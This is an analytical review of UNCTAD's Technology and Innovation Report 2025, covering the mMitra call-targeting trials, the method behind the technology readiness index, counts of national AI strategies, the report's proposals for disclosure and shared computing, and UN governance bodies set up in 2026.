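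The first number looks like a misreading. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), about 40 per cent is the share of women who fail to listen for more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answer, and many of these women are still enrolled. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) puts the dropout rate at roughly 22 per cent within the first three months.

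The 30 per cent comes from a trial by Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. A "restless bandit" is a mathematical problem named after slot machines: a planner can pull only a few of many arms each round, and every arm keeps changing whether or not anyone pulls it. Here each woman is an arm and each call is a pull. In any week she is either engaging, meaning that she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or not. From earlier records the team estimated how likely women like her were to listen the following week, with and without a call. It then gave her a priority score, the Whittle index:

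W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is her current state, Q is the total future reward the planner can expect, mostly from her listening, and λ is an imaginary bonus for leaving her alone. The larger the bonus needed to make leaving her alone as good as calling, the more a call is worth. A woman scores low if she would come back without a call, or if no call would bring her back. The score therefore measures how much difference a call would make rather than her risk of dropping out.

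The trial randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups for seven weeks in 2021. Staff called women selected by the model in one group, called women in order of enrolment date in another, and called women in the third only if they asked. Mate and colleagues counted an "engagement drop" for each week of listening lost since the start. The third group had 1,944 drops. Calls by enrolment date prevented 101 of them, which could easily be chance, and calls to women selected by the model prevented 622, or 32 per cent.

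Losses fell by about 30 per cent, but engagement rose by only about 3 per cent. Preventing 622 drops over seven weeks meant that about 89 more women were listening in an average week than the roughly 3,400 in the group without calls. That is still a decent result for about 225 calls a week. The model's advantage over calling by date was less certain than its advantage over no calls. If the model and calling by date worked equally well, a difference this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

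*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reported that two follow-up studies in 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 women, found no significant reduction in drops. UNCTAD's report doesn't mention these results, which had been public for two years. Yet the model's predictions were more accurate in the second follow-up than in the successful trial. This can happen because average accuracy counts every woman equally, while only the ranking at the top of the list determines who gets a call.

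The researchers then trained the model to choose good calls rather than make accurate predictions. In a later trial with 9,000 women, this version reduced drops by 31 per cent, against 10 per cent for the older method, according to a 2026 review by Verma and colleagues. The researchers also looked for effects on health. Average scores for still taking calcium after the birth rose from 0.24 to 0.31, and those for knowing the baby's weight from 0.77 to 0.84, while the rise for iron tablets could more easily be due to chance. This part of the research compared women who received a call with similar women the model had also picked but nobody called, so it is good evidence that the calls help, but not that the model chose better than a nurse would have.

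### Slow change or a faster break

mMitra supports the expectation of slow change better than anything in the report's own argument. Work began in spring 2020, regular use in April 2022, and the project ended in summer 2025 having helped over 350,000 mothers. Much of the effort went into things that a cleverer model would not obviously have fixed. The team had to fill gaps in the data, fit the software to ARMMAN's limited computers, and respect a rule about how often staff could ring the same woman.

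Some people expect AI to have large effects, but slowly. Si Tou and Vezzani cite a 2017 paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson both for the view that the effects could take decades and for the view that they will be large. Acemoglu doubts that the effects will be large. He argues that AI's early successes came from easy tasks, and that harder ones will yield less. By "easy" he means tasks with a clear link between an action and a successful result, and enough data to learn that link. Treating a psychiatric illness is hard in this sense.

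The remark is out of date if "easy" means easy for people, because AI models have improved greatly since early 2025 and now do research-level mathematics and large programming jobs. It holds up better if "easy" is used in Acemoglu's sense, because a computer can check a proof and tests can catch many faults in a program. Deciding which mother to call is much closer to the tasks he considers hard. The result of a call takes weeks to appear, and in the early studies more than 80 per cent of the women never received one, so the researchers had little data on what a call would have done for them.

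The argument for expecting faster change is that many users of AI won't need the equivalent of a new factory, which makes the electric motor a misleading comparison. ARMMAN's partners built a model for one decision, whereas a general chatbot doesn't need a new model for each question and can reach people through software they already have. MkulimaGPT, another of the report's cases, advises Tanzanian maize farmers through an ordinary messaging app. AI that writes programs could also take over much of the fitting and repair that occupied the mMitra team.

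Both views may be right, but about different workers. Farming and health care in poor countries depend on electricity, local data and trained staff, so slow change seems more likely there. Outsourced office work may change faster. Si Tou and Vezzani suggest that developing countries might have time to learn from what happens in richer ones, because fewer of their workers are exposed. Call-centre agents in the Philippines did not have that time, because an American company decided when to install their AI assistant. The report notes that such a company may then hire less skilled people at lower wages, or eventually replace its agents.

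## How the report measures readiness and what it asks governments to do

Si Tou and Vezzani compare countries mainly by using UNCTAD's frontier technologies readiness index, which ranks 170 countries by technological readiness. The Philippines comes 60th, 49 places higher than its income per person would suggest.

### What goes into the readiness index

The index combines nine statistics in five categories:

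- *Digital networks*: the share of people online and the average download speed.
- *Skills*: expected years of schooling and the share of workers in high-skill jobs.
- *Research*: the number of scientific publications and patents on frontier technologies.
- *Industry*: high-technology products as a share of goods exports, and services that firms can deliver digitally as a share of services exports.
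- *Finance*: credit to the private sector as a share of GDP.

None of the nine measures AI on its own. Si Tou and Vezzani put them on a common scale and then use principal component analysis, a technique that replaces overlapping statistics with a few combined ones, called components. Three components (C) keep over 80 per cent of the variation between countries, and Annex III gives their weights:

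index = 0.50 × C1 + 0.35 × C2 + 0.15 × C3

A final rescaling gives the highest-scoring country 1 and the lowest 0. The weights of 50, 35 and 15 per cent apply to the components, not to the five categories, and the annex does not show what each component contains. A minister therefore can't work out how much the country's score would rise if, for example, schooling improved.

Sierra Leone comes last in the table, one place below South Sudan, although it ranks above South Sudan in four of the five categories. In the fifth, finance, Sierra Leone is 170th and South Sudan 167th, which seems too small a difference to outweigh the other four. A missing figure might explain the result.

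| Rank in 2024 | Overall | Networks | Skills | Research | Industry | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 4 | 17 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Singapore | 5 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| China | 21 | 101 | 64 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| India | 36 | 99 | 113 | 3 | 10 | 70 |
| Brazil | 38 | 38 | 59 | 18 | 50 | 41 |

India has the largest gap between readiness and income that Si Tou and Vezzani report, at 76 places. It ranks 36th in the index but would rank about 112th by GDP per person. They see this gap as a sign of strong potential and credit research and industry for it. But part of the gap comes from India's size, because the research category counts total publications and patents rather than the number per person. India's ranks for networks and skills, which adjust for population, are close to what its income would suggest.

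Ranks also exaggerate small differences, as Si Tou and Vezzani warn. Slovakia, the United Arab Emirates, India, Cyprus and Brazil rank 34th to 38th, but all score 0.74.

### Leaders, creators, practitioners and laggards

The index covers all 17 frontier technologies, so Si Tou and Vezzani add a separate assessment for AI. They sort countries into four groups by their capacity for adoption and development:

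- **Leaders** have a high capacity for both.
- **Creators** have a high capacity for development but a low one for adoption.
- **Practitioners** have a high capacity for adoption but a low one for development.
- **Laggards** have a low capacity for both.

The report draws this grid three times, for infrastructure, data and skills. Each time, it uses a single statistic as a proxy for each capacity and the world average as the line between high and low.

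| | Stand-in for adoption | Stand-in for development |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Share of people online | Total investment in telecommunications |
| Data | Price of fixed broadband relative to income | Total fixed-broadband traffic |
| Skills | Share of working-age people with an advanced degree | Developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a share of working-age people |

Seychelles is a practitioner in infrastructure but a creator in skills, the opposite corner of the grid. The difference has a lot to do with the choice of statistics. The report measures telecoms investment in total dollars, which puts a country of little more than 100,000 people at a severe disadvantage, but it measures developers as a share of the population, so a small country can do well.

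Nigeria benefits from the use of totals. It counts as a creator in infrastructure because its telecoms investment is high, though less than half of its people have a stable Internet connection. If Nigeria and Seychelles each invested $20 per person, Nigeria's total would be roughly 2,000 times as large. Si Tou and Vezzani use a logarithmic scale, which shrinks such gaps without removing them. Telecoms investment also pays for phone masts and cables, so it is weak evidence that anyone in Nigeria could train an AI model.

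Si Tou and Vezzani deliberately mix totals and shares to show how a country's size affects its options. This is reasonable, since a big country can support an AI industry that a small one cannot, but it makes the three grids hard to compare. India has 12.8 million developers on GitHub, second only to the United States with 19.7 million, yet the skills grid uses only their share of its population. The same measure puts developers at 27 per cent of Singapore's working-age population, which is hard to believe and suggests that many accounts don't belong to working programmers who live there.

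Si Tou and Vezzani call their assessments "snapshots" and advise governments to carry out fuller ones. A government should do this before it bases spending decisions on its place in the grid.

### AI as industrial policy

In chapter IV, Si Tou and Vezzani treat AI policy as part of industrial policy, which they define as any government effort to improve conditions for business or steer the economy towards more promising activities. One reason they give for government intervention is that new industries need several things at once. For example, a company may not build a data centre where there are no engineers, who may leave if there is no data centre to work in, so a government can try to develop both together.

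The Technology and Innovation Report 2025 acknowledges that it is difficult for governments to decide when to intervene. Intervening early is cheap, but nobody knows at that stage which technologies will succeed. By the time this is clear, changing course costs much more.

Their three main models are very different economies:

- **China** intervenes directly in support of national political goals. In 2017 it set out a plan to become a leading AI innovator by 2030. It encouraged companies first and regulated them later, with rules for generative AI in 2023.
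- **The European Union** starts from the protection of rights. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk ones, but leaves most AI largely alone.
- **The United States** has traditionally regulated lightly. Si Tou and Vezzani concentrate on its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a $250 billion package for research and chip manufacturing.

The Technology and Innovation Report 2025 argues that the three approaches are converging on cautious regulation and heavy public investment. The evidence for investment is good, but the only evidence for American regulation is a set of White House principles and a Californian bill on testing AI models. Chapter IV describes the bill as a possible "major shift", but the state's governor vetoed it, according to a box in chapter V.

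Poorer countries cannot match these budgets, so Si Tou and Vezzani suggest that many of them should start by supporting the adoption of AI. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, a farming project combines Internet coverage and digital services with repairs to rural roads. But Si Tou and Vezzani warn that a country that only adopts AI may never catch up, because the technology changes too fast for it to learn by imitation. So they want every country to plan for developing AI in the long term.

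The report's advice is sensible, but it offers little help to a ministry that has money for either rural broadband or a computing centre, but not both. For most poor countries, broadband seems the safer choice because it is useful even if the country never develops any AI.

The evidence on which policies work is also weak. Governments have evaluated only about 10 per cent of the AI policies that the OECD surveyed. In the same data, which include only a few developing countries, those countries devote a larger share of their policy measures to AI for public services (11 per cent, against 4 per cent in developed countries) and a smaller share to research grants. Si Tou and Vezzani see some value in this because officials learn about AI by using it, but they don't want it to replace support for research and business.

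### How many countries have an AI strategy

UNCTAD's claim that less than a third of developing countries have an AI strategy is based on data for the end of 2023 from Stanford University's AI Index, published in 2024. Si Tou and Vezzani take a total of 89 national strategies from the same index. About two thirds of developed countries had a strategy, and only six of the 89 belonged to least developed countries, the UN's category for low-income countries with the most severe obstacles to development.

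These numbers aren't quite consistent. The readiness index includes 46 developed countries, and if two thirds of them had a strategy, they account for about 31 of the 89 strategies. That leaves about 58 for the other 149 members of UNCTAD, which means nearly 40 per cent of them had one. The 89 may include strategies that governments were still drafting. Si Tou and Vezzani write "around one third", which is safer than the press release's wording.

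The share with an AI strategy is probably higher now, since governments rarely withdraw a strategy altogether. UNCTAD still gave the figure as "fewer than a third" in its October 2025 account of UNCTAD16, where Ghana's trade minister described her country's ten-year AI strategy.

A strategy is also a poor measure of what a country can do. In 2019, Sierra Leone became one of the first two least developed countries to have one, but it comes last in the readiness index. Si Tou and Vezzani warn that strategies may remain declarations if governments don't fund and staff them.

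### The 118 countries

The figure of 118 countries comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that reported in 2024. It checked which countries had taken part in seven international initiatives:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
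- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (2024)

The G7 countries took part in all of these initiatives, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. But most countries had little chance of joining several of them, because the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe restrict their membership.

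The list also leaves out the UN's own work. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which Si Tou and Vezzani call the first global standard, and the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. UNCTAD therefore goes too far when it later describes countries as "absent from global AI governance discussions". It would be accurate to say that they are not party to any of seven initiatives outside the UN.

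The underlying complaint is still fair. The Council of Europe's convention is the first legally binding treaty on AI, and countries that did not help to draft it may later face pressure to follow it. Voting for a General Assembly resolution gives a country much less influence than helping to draft a treaty.

UNCTAD's later phrase has also been out of date since July 2026, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that the meeting gave every country "a seat at the table". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as 163 country delegations. Of the UN's 193 members, 75 are not among the 118. Even if all 75 attended, at least 85 or so of the 118 must have attended too.

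### Public disclosure by AI companies

Chapter V's first proposal is that companies with large AI systems should report publicly on them, much as many already report on their environmental and social effects. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, a policy brief from June 2025, repeats the idea.

A company would assess a system's effects on jobs, human rights, safety and the environment before and after releasing it. The company would also explain how the system makes decisions and what data it uses, and auditors would check the reports. Si Tou and Vezzani expect the scheme to begin with voluntary certification and become compulsory once common standards exist. Companies that failed to comply could face fines or limits on where they may use their systems.

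The Technology and Innovation Report 2025 raises one objection to its own proposal, that large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. In response, it recommends keeping the rules flexible and giving small companies extra support. Exempting small companies would be simpler and would fit a proposal aimed at large-scale systems.

A harder problem is that companies can't fully explain how their models reach decisions. Si Tou and Vezzani acknowledge elsewhere in the chapter that AI systems often work as "black boxes". Disclosure could still be useful if it focused on what companies do know, such as test results, data sources and past failures.

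Enforcement is the weakest part of the disclosure proposal. UN forums could discuss a common standard, but only national authorities could fine a company or restrict its products. Si Tou and Vezzani argue that small countries lack the power to regulate the largest firms. Compulsory disclosure would face the same problem. Enforcement would probably depend on the United States, China or the European Union. If one of them required public reports, smaller countries could read them for free, which may be the best argument for the proposal.

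### Shared computing, open data and training

For infrastructure, Si Tou and Vezzani propose the CERN-style computing facility that Grynspan later promoted at UNCTAD16. Researchers from many countries could use it, and its computers could be spread over several centres linked by fast connections. Governments would also build digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for purposes such as identification, payments and data exchange. During the pandemic, Togo used such a system to pay social assistance to about 450,000 people within a week.

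The obvious objection to a public facility is its cost. By the report's figures, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion and the European Commission $1.1 billion. A public facility could hardly compete with the leading companies at that scale. It might also have to buy most of its processors from Nvidia, which had 90 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in large-scale computing, and would then do little to reduce that company's power.

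A modest facility could still be useful without competing with them, for example by letting researchers adapt existing models to local languages or crops. The members would have to agree on who pays, where the machines go and who uses them first, and the chapter offers little guidance on any of these. Without a rule that reserves time for poorer members, the countries with the most skilled researchers would probably use most of the available time.

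For data, Si Tou and Vezzani propose open innovation, with international bodies connecting the many separate collections of open data and software and agreeing on common standards. This is cheaper than building data centres, but open data can expose private information, and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run many of the new collections. Free software helps most where people already have the computers and skills to use it.

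Training is meant to address the lack of skills. Si Tou and Vezzani propose an international AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and advice. They also want the more advanced developing countries to share expertise with others through regional research centres and trade agreements. This is probably the easiest proposal to start because a few willing governments could begin without a global agreement.

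### What the UN has done since

The UN has since created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the report describes as plans. Member states had already committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so neither was UNCTAD's idea.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has experts from all five UN regions and first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political support, and lose influence if they don't keep the two in balance. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, mainly warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's job is to assess evidence, so it could strengthen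 the case for disclosure or shared computing but could not set up either.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026). It ended with a summary by its two chairs, the representatives of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than binding decisions. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists persistent divides in computing power, data and skills among the summary's points of growing agreement. This closely matches UNCTAD's diagnosis, but governments were already discussing these gaps before the report came out in April 2025, so the match is weak evidence of the report's influence.

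The Dialogue adopted none of the chapter V proposals. Its chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments disagree about human rights in particular. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The article suggests that access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments, which would favour UNCTAD's shared facility over its disclosure scheme.

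Disclosure has a little support elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in the summer's meetings generally agreed that AI needs more independent evaluation, which is similar to the audits UNCTAD wants. It also reports that China hopes to build alternative institutions for governing AI, which could make a single worldwide standard harder to reach.

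The representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They also have to help governments agree on priorities for international AI governance before the UN reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. A shared computing facility could become one of those priorities, but governments would still have to decide who pays for it.
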